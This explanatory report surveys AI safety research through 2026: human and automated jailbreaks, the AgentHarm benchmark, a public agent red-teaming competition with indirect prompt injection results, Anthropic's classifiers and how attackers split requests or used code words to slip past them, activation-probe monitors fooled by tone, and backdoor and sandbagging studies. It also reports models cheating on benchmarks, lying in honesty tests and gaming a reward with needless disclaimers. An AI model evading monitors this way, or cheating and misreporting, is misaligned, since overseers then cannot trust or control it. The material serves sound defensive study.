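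Dossier's hostile commentary *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* accused the signatories of seeking the same power over AI that they condemned in Anthropic. It described them as a faction that wants to shut development down, which doesn't fit Verdon. The complaint applies better to groups that plan strict controls on computing than to the signatories, whose statement proposes none.

Hendrycks had a possible conflict of interest here too, because xAI competes with Anthropic. He was still advising xAI in October 2025. The list of signatories gives only his position at CAIS, so it does not show whether he had left xAI by the time he signed.

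KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported that, after the share sale, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He still considered a full stop neither feasible nor desirable. He had been calling for a slowdown since September, so the timing alone does not show that the statement had any influence.

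### How much the advocacy owes to the experiments

CAIS sorts its research into "technical" and "conceptual" work, and both deterrence papers are conceptual. The connection to experiments is closest for misuse. The group can measure how much a model knows about viruses and how easily an attacker gets past its refusals, and these measurements support requiring tests before release, as SB 1047 would have done. They also support the nonproliferation part of the strategy. The group's safeguards for open-weight models have not held up under determined fine-tuning, which makes guarding the weights more important.

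The argument about sabotage between states depends on how governments judge threats, which language model benchmarks can't measure. It relies on Cold War history and on reasoning about incentives, similar to the reasoning in the 2023 paper on natural selection. The argument may still be right, but its lead author's careful experimental work on other questions isn't evidence for it.

The statement criticized Anthropic, but the company's models had the best results in both MASK and CheatBench, which CAIS had published seven weeks earlier. Claude Fable 5.1 did, however, cheat about as often as GPT-6 Astra. As Exame noted, the statement is not a technical test of Anthropic's models. Its signatories object to the company's speed and its broken commitment, and a company can build comparatively honest models while being reckless about how fast it builds the next ones.

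## Refusal robustness against skilled attackers and in agents, 2025 and 2026

HarmBench tested chatbots mainly against automated attacks, most of which had to succeed with a single message. A determined person can keep talking to a chatbot for half an hour, change tactics after each refusal, and ask someone else to try. Companies were also connecting language models to email, browsers and payment systems, so attackers could seek harmful actions as well as harmful answers. From mid-2024, testers began to account for persistent human attackers and harmful actions.

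### Human attackers over several turns

For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (August 2024), Li, Han and colleagues had experienced testers at Scale AI attack four published defenses built on Llama 3 8B. Two of the defenses, Representation Rerouting and Cygnet, came from the circuit breakers paper. The testers worked on 240 HarmBench requests through an ordinary chat window, without access to the weights. Up to three testers tried each request, for at most 30 minutes each. Other people and then GPT-4o checked the apparent successes.

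The team also ran six automated attacks on the three defenses whose weights were public and counted a request as broken if any of the six succeeded. Human attackers' success rates were still 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher. They succeeded on 70.4% of requests against Cygnet, whose developers had reported an average of 0.8% in their own, different tests. Successful human attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average. Cygnet had looked more robust than Representation Rerouting under automated attacks, but people broke Cygnet more often.

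The testers also attacked a model that had undergone RMU unlearning. On 43 WMDP biology questions, rewritten to require full answers, they beat the six automated attacks combined by 25.6 points. The work was harder for testers without biosecurity training and took 240 hours in all.

The human attackers could also send several messages, and about 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks used more than one. The results therefore don't show how much of the advantage came from human ingenuity and how much from longer conversations. Li and colleagues suggested limiting people to one message to find out. They also cautioned that human testing costs orders of magnitude more than automated testing. Cost matters when comparing attack methods fairly, but a defense that fails within 20 minutes has still failed, even if the testing was expensive.

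### Malicious tasks for agents

Two months later, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) published *AgentHarm*, a test of agents that receive openly malicious instructions. The team, from Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute, wrote 110 tasks, ten for each of 11 kinds of harm, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Each task has a detailed and a vaguer version, and each version comes with and without a hint about which tool to use first, making 440 variants. An agent needs between two and eight tools to finish a task. The tools are simulated, so agents send no real emails or payments.

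AgentHarm, like StrongREJECT, which Alexandra Souly had also led, awards points for carrying out the task, not just for failing to refuse. In one task, the agent must order a forged passport. The rubric checks whether it used all the necessary tools in the right order, emailed the right address, and requested a passport with the right details. An agent that meets only some of these conditions gets partial credit. A language model judges narrow points, such as what the agent requested in the email, and a program checks the rest.

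| Model | Harm score, plain request | Refusals, plain request | Harm score, jailbreak | Refusals, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 1.1% | 80.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 48.9% | 72.7% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 78.5% | 56.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 68.7% | 16.7% |

The jailbreak was one fixed template that had worked on chatbots, slightly adapted for agents. It barely reduced the models' skill. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not refuse, it scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks and 82% on harmless versions of them. This seems to contradict StrongREJECT's finding that jailbreaks make answers worse, but AgentHarm's tasks are fairly easy, so a moderate loss of skill might not show.

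Adding an instruction to refuse harmful requests raised GPT-4o's refusal rate under the jailbreak from 13.6% to 89.4% but did not raise Mistral Large 2's. The team had not adapted the jailbreak template to this instruction, so an attacker who did might undo GPT-4o's gain.

### The 2025 agent competition

In AgentHarm, the user is the attacker. An agent with an honest user is also at risk, because someone else can hide instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent reads. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

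From March 8 to April 6, 2025, Gray Swan ran a public competition that tested AI agents against skilled attackers. The UK AI Security Institute and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored it. Zou and colleagues described the results in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by trying to make agents break their own rules in 44 simulated workplaces and shops. The agents ran on 22 leading models, and the competitors did not know which model they were attacking. An automatic judge evaluated each attempt, and government experts could decide appeals.

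Competitors made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of them (about 3.4%) succeeded. The table instead divides successes by user sessions, which gives higher rates.

| Violation | Direct attack | Indirect attack | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Adopting a forbidden objective | 7.0% | not tested | 7.0% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
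| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

Indirect attacks succeeded nearly five times as often as direct ones, probably because refusal training teaches a model to be wary of users' requests, while an agent has to read outside documents to do its job. Competitors repeatedly broke every model on every kind of behavior they were assigned.

The organizers then selected 4,700 successful attacks as the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark and ran it on 19 models. With one attempt per behavior, the attacks caused violations on 20 to 60% of behaviors, and with ten attempts the figure was close to 100% for most models. These rates are high partly because the benchmark consists of attacks that had already worked, a selection effect it shares with ImageNet-A. But the attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition. The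 organizers planned to keep the benchmark private and refresh it with new attacks.

Greater size, general ability or reasoning time did not reliably make a model more robust. GPT-4.5, for example, was much larger than GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack. Attacks that worked on the most robust models usually worked on the others too, so one new attack could affect many companies' products.

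### Classifiers around the model

HarmBench had left out filters, but in early 2025 Anthropic made them its main defense against weapons-related jailbreaks and paid people to attack them. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company first writes a "constitution" that lists allowed and forbidden kinds of content. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude then generates many example requests and replies, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains one classifier on these examples to screen users' messages and another to screen the model's replies.

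On 10,000 generated attack prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and increased computing costs by 23.7%.

The human tests are better evidence, because people could adapt their attacks to the classifiers. Anthropic challenged outsiders to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to a whole list of forbidden questions. In about 3,000 hours, 183 people failed to find one against a prototype, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then put the improved version online for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking it, and four got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Attacks were easier in this demonstration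 than they would be in practice, because an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic did not repair the classifiers during the week.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Attackers had exploited the separation between the two original classifiers by splitting a request into innocent-looking pieces or getting the model to answer in code words. The new classifier reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it. This raised the compute needed for screening by half, so the team added a first stage that uses little compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to the new classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which checks activations the model has already computed for signs of harm. The circuit breakers team had tested a similar monitor in 2024.

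| System | Attempts by testers | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Two stages with probes | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it extracts at least half the detail an unprotected model would give on more than five of eight questions. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to computation, and the system refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

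The evidence for lower cost is stronger than the evidence for greater robustness, which rests on small numbers of vulnerabilities. At the first system's rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The prizes and questions also changed between some of the tests.

The time attackers needed is more informative. Universal jailbreaks of the separate classifiers took 27 hours on average, and the only one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Qi and colleagues had recommended a similar measure, modeled on the ratings for safes. Experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks of the two-stage system, but they needed a lot of effort and automated tools. Nobody found one for the final system in 1,700 hours.

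### What companies reported in 2026

Developers' system cards, which report their tests of new models, now usually give prompt injection success rates by number of attempts. On a Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. Evidently, attacks succeed quickly in some situations and almost never in others.

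Attack success depends just as much on the setting. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reported that all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

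Later models did much better. In another Gray Swan test, attackers got through to Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that browser attacks failed in all 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample, the true success rate could be as high as about 2%. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 rejected few harmless requests and handled harmful conversations about as well as Opus 4.8, though it sometimes gave too much detail when the aim was to reduce harm to the user.

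OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). These are OpenAI's own results and can't be compared with Gray Swan's rates.

By December 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon (2.3%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (2.5%) had Gray Swan's best scores within 15 attempts, where lower is better, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst, at 94.3%. For help with chemical weapons, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. These safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

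### Is the field making progress?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Position*, a paper first released in February 2025, that research on attacks and defenses had become harder in three ways. The version for the 2026 ICML conference is titled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress".

- Problems are harder to define. Unlike a wrong image label, "harmful" text has no formal definition, and the attacker can write anything and in some settings even retrain the model.
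- They are harder to solve. People still find better jailbreaks than algorithms do, so defenders can't train automatically against the strongest attacks, as they can for images.
- They are harder to evaluate. Language models judge the results, and an output filter that resembles the judge can score almost perfectly while missing whatever the judge misses. Companies also change their models without notice, so nobody can repeat a test exactly.

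Rando and colleagues saw little hope of solving the vaguer problem of defending language models, because the easier one of defending image classifiers remains largely unsolved after a decade. They wanted papers to state their purpose. They thought a demonstration of real danger could use a loose definition of harm, but work meant to advance the science should study narrow, exact problems, as image researchers had done with the norm bound.

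They also considered the objection that preventing jailbreaks might be easier than classifying images correctly, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs. They answered that an attacker can break a harmful question into harmless ones. Another objection was that layers of filters might make attacks rare enough, and they replied that complicated and secret systems are difficult for outsiders to examine. They agreed that newer models seem harder to attack, but thought this was progress against typical attacks, with little change in the worst case.

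Later evidence supports both sides. In October 2025, researchers reported that attackers who adapted to each defense overcame most of the defenses they tested. But the fall in Opus 5's rates and the hours people spent attacking Anthropic's classifiers are hard to attribute to a lenient judge. They show that attacks came to require more effort, which is what a company needs from a safeguard, though an easy attack may still exist. Anthropic argues that its probes are harder to fool than the text a model writes. Rando and colleagues point out that similar detectors for adversarial images later failed against new attacks.

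Human testers are also too slow to keep up with every new model. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* introduced an automated attacker trained through self-play, partly because the company's latest models had already reached the top of common robustness tests. If such attackers become as good as people, defenders could train against strong attacks, as they did with image models.

### Researchers and the companies they test

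Much of this work now takes place in companies. Nicholas Carlini has moved from Google to Anthropic, where Javier Rando also works. Gray Swan's founders came from Carnegie Mellon University. One of them, Zico Kolter, co-wrote the 2023 suffix paper and the circuit breakers paper, and is now the company's chief scientist. He has also chaired OpenAI's safety committee. *AgentHarm* lists Hendrycks under both Gray Swan and CAIS, although he had given up his stake in the company by then.

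Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI laboratories and publicly ranks their models. In its December announcement, Gray Swan (2026) said that it pays for its public tests itself, controls the findings and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. Gray Swan and Nvidia developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks together. Nvidia's poor result on prompt injection suggests that the partnership did not bias the scoring in its favor.

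Outsiders can't fully check the rankings because Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. On the tracker's measure of cheating, GPT-6 Astra was among the models that cheated in fewer than 10% of runs, but it averaged 47% on CheatBench. CheatBench's planted shortcuts may explain the gap, but confirming that would require comparing its tasks with the tracker's private items.

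## The 2021 problems set against the work that followed

Resistance to attack was one of the twelve problems on the 2021 list. The Center for AI Safety's research page, where each project has a date and usually a label, gives a first idea of what happened to the other eleven. In November 2026 it listed 47 projects, 38 technical and nine conceptual.

| Year | Anomaly detection | Robustness | Machine ethics | Other technical | Conceptual |
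|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2018 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2019 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2022 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2023 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2024 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2025 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 2026 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 16 | 7 | 12 | 9 |

Hendrycks and his co-authors gave anomaly detection their top score for importance in September 2021, but the last project under that label dates from November 2019. The robustness label covers eight projects up to 2021 and eight from 2023 on, but their focus changed. Seven of the earlier eight concern image classifiers. The last of them, PixMix (December 2021), uses dreamlike pictures to make classifiers safer. Six of the later eight concern language models, and the other two, both from October 2023, return to attacks on image classifiers.

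The page lists only a selection of the group's work, so a missing topic is weak evidence that the group ignored it. MMLU, the group's best-known benchmark, does not appear. Neither do the two trojan competitions, so the page shows no work on backdoors. The dates and labels are also imprecise. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* came out in 2022 but is dated 2023, and AgentHarm is labeled "Benchmarks" while HarmBench, a similar test, is labeled "Robustness". A difference of one or two projects therefore means little, but the near disappearance of image research is too large to be explained by labeling.

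### The same shift across the field

Other researchers also turned to language models. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) examined 80,814 papers from five large conferences. Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". There were 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, while the total number of papers only slightly more than doubled between 2022 and 2025. The Berkeley group's first language-model tests came in 2020, before that surge.

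*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences, aiming to show that safety research neglects harm to Black communities. Its counts also show that safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The share of safety papers devoted to understanding models fell from 56% to 33%, while the share devoted to attacking or constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. The 2020 shares are imprecise because they are based on so few papers; 18% of 34 is about six.

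Silva and Oduro counted attacks on language models as safety but put uncertainty estimates and the robustness of image classifiers in a separate class called reliability. Their figures therefore can't show that safety researchers abandoned image classifiers, because their definition of safety excluded that work. The definition does reflect current usage, though, since they took it from AI companies' safety frameworks and recent research agendas. Of 1,882 papers that an earlier classification counted as safety under the broad 2021 meaning, Silva and Oduro put 27% under safety, 31% under reliability and 32% under general machine learning. Some in the last group only used the word "safe" in another sense, but much of what the 2021 list covered is no longer called safety.

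A broader definition makes the growth look less dramatic. *Brainrot* (2026) counted about 600 safety papers at leading conferences in 2022 (9%) and over 2,000 in 2025 (about 12%). Researchers continue to study distribution shift. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) counted 217 papers on generalizing to unfamiliar data, compared with 119 on automated interpretability. It found only 59 on detecting outliers.

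### Where each problem went

The table splits two of the 2021 problems into two rows each, so that calibration, honesty, backdoors and hazardous capabilities appear separately. "The group" means Hendrycks, CAIS and their regular collaborators.

| Problem in 2021 | Successor for language models | Mainly studied by | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tail events | Agents facing rephrased requests and failing tools | Others | Reliability rises more slowly than accuracy |
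| Adversaries | HarmBench, circuit breakers, prompt injection tests | The group and companies | Attacks take more effort but still succeed |
| Anomaly detection | Monitors that read messages and activations | Companies | In use, but weak on unfamiliar inputs |
| Calibration | Confidence that the model states in words | Others | Better in recent models, but uneven |
| Honesty | MASK | The group | No general remedy; leading models lied in 27 to 63% of MASK's tests in 2025 |
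| Backdoors | Trojan competitions, then tests for hidden abilities | The group, then others | Finding an unknown trigger remains hard |
| Hazardous capabilities | WMDP, Virology Capabilities Test | The group, companies and governments | Testable, but hard to remove from a finished model |
| Value learning | Utility Engineering, MoReBench | The group | Models predict common moral judgments well, which does not ensure good conduct |
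| Proxy gaming | CheatBench | The group and companies | Nine agents averaged cheating scores of 11 to 78% |
| Cyberdefense | No successor from the group | Others | Companies try to block attackers without blocking defenders |
| Forecasting | One dataset, from June 2022 | No later project on the CAIS page | No direct successor from the group |

The table omits three alignment problems. MACHIAVELLI continued the work on turning values into action, and MoReBench, a 2025 test of moral reasoning, is close to work on value clarification. No project on the page clearly continues the work on unintended consequences.

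The systemic safety heading covered cyberdefense and forecasting. The group later tried to influence governments through legislation and strategy papers rather than forecasting tools. Its remaining interest in cybersecurity was mostly about misuse, as in WMDP's questions about hacking.

Proxy gaming and honesty were separate problems in 2021 but have since overlapped. According to Phan and colleagues, Anthropic rolled back a training run in which agents had learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

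*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton, is the closest counterpart to the group's early corruption benchmark. The researchers tested 15 models, released over about two years, on customer service and general assistant tasks. They ran each task five times, rephrased the instructions, renamed data fields, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. To score robustness, they divided an agent's accuracy under these changes by its normal accuracy, capping the result at 1. For example, an agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75, while a weaker agent that falls from 40% to 36% scores 0.9 and so counts as more robust (invented figures). Relative mCE was also designed to separate robustness from general ability.

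Most agents coped with failing tools, but many did worse when someone rephrased a request. Overall reliability improved only slightly on the assistant tasks and moderately on the customer service tasks. Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, one with 26 tasks, and tested everyday disturbances rather than anything like the 2010 stock market crash, which the 2021 paper gave as an example of a long-tail event.

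### Calibration in words

A chatbot assigns probabilities to the next word, not to its whole answer as an image classifier does, and companies often hide these probabilities. Researchers now commonly ask the model to state how sure it is, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggested in 2021.

To test 15 models this way, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, wrote 200 private four-option questions. Some have answers that almost nobody could know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on April 1, 2026. They used the Brier score, on which lower is better. A model that guesses and always says 25% scores 0.1875:

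$$0.25 \times (0.25 - 1)^2 + 0.75 \times (0.25 - 0)^2 = 0.1875$$

A model that always claims certainty gets a score equal to its error rate. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored about the same (0.105). Five models did worse than the honest guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues concluded that calibration and accuracy differ, partly because the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. But the two leading models had the same score to three decimal places. The five models that did worse than guessing despite reasonable accuracy are better evidence. The group's own *Safetywashing* study had found that the Brier score largely tracks accuracy, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a model judges itself better.

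Several methods train models to report their confidence more accurately. *ConfTuner* (Li, 2025) fine-tuned models on a version of the Brier score, which rewards truthful reporting. A model with a 70% chance of being right gets an expected Brier score of 0.21 if it reports 70% and 0.25 if it reports 90%, and lower scores are better. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models start out using a narrow range of confidence values, so reinforcement learning rarely tries the others. Fine-tuning the models to use a wider range before reinforcement learning improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

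A model's activations may also indicate whether its answer is right better than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in models' activations that predicts correctness well and is almost at right angles to the direction for stated confidence. Reading the internal estimate and steering the stated confidence to match it reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. This applies the read-and-steer approach of the group's 2023 representation engineering paper to a problem the group had mostly left to others.

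Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. But an agent that always reports 70% confidence and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence doesn't help in deciding which results to check. They therefore also measured how well confidence separates successes from failures, using AUROC, as the 2016 baseline paper had. This generally improved on the customer service tasks but not on the assistant tasks, where some of the newest models were worse.

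### From anomalies to misuse monitors

The 2016 baseline needed no examples of anomalies, because it flagged any input on which the classifier's confidence was low. Companies now train monitors to recognize particular kinds of misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) described the work behind the monitors Google uses in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The paper's probes, like Anthropic's, read the model's activations, and they cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as having another language model read each request.

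Distribution shift was the main difficulty. Training on long documents was expensive, so the team trained on short ones, and standard probes then did badly on long ones. For example, a probe might score every token and raise an alarm if the average is above zero. If a 1,000-token document has ten harmful tokens in a row that score 8 each, and the rest score −0.5, the average is about −0.4 and there is no alarm. The team's new designs instead use either the highest single-token score or the highest average over any ten neighboring tokens. Both are 8 here, so either would raise the alarm.

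The probe can also pass doubtful cases to a larger model. Sending 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) had proposed the same arrangement. That paper's probe was sensitive to tone, and prompts recommending "responsible money laundering" could fool it.

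Kramár and colleagues acknowledged that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt. Their tests included kinds of attack missing from the training data, such as jailbreaks, but every attack concerned cybersecurity. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues wanted anomaly detection partly to catch new strategies invented by malicious users. A probe trained on examples of cyberattacks is unlikely to detect an entirely different kind of misuse, so these monitors solve only part of that problem.

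A good AUROC also doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones per million requests. The 2021 paper warned of alarm fatigue, in which operators stop responding after too many false alarms. The Gemini team gave the most weight to false alarms when it set its thresholds. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), an audit of monitors for agents, notes that a monitor can have an AUROC of 0.998 without having identified malicious content. Monitors can also go out of date when developers update the model.

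Published research on monitoring is still sparse. Silva and Oduro found that only 18 of 2,182 safety papers were mainly about monitoring, although some of the 124 papers on safeguards probably cover similar topics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that companies had consistently done little research on risks that arise after deployment.

### Backdoors after the competitions

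In 2021, Hendrycks and his co-authors asked for contests between people who plant backdoors and people who look for them, and the group ran two, in 2022 and 2023. The CAIS page lists no later project on detecting backdoors.

Part of the problem has since become a question about hidden abilities. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* used password-locked models to show that testers can sometimes recover a hidden ability without the password. Testers may therefore not need to find the trigger to learn what a model can do. But they have to know which ability to look for, so this does not help against a planted behavior that nobody has thought of.

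The 2021 authors wanted models with deliberately planted flaws for testing detectors. Researchers now call these "model organisms," after the laboratory animals that biologists study. Silva and Oduro counted three papers with model organisms as their main topic, and none of their 19 categories of safety research is specifically about backdoors. Papers on backdoors in image classifiers probably fell into other categories, so these counts understate the work. The group still took the danger seriously in May 2026, when it published *AI Deterrence by Betrayal*.
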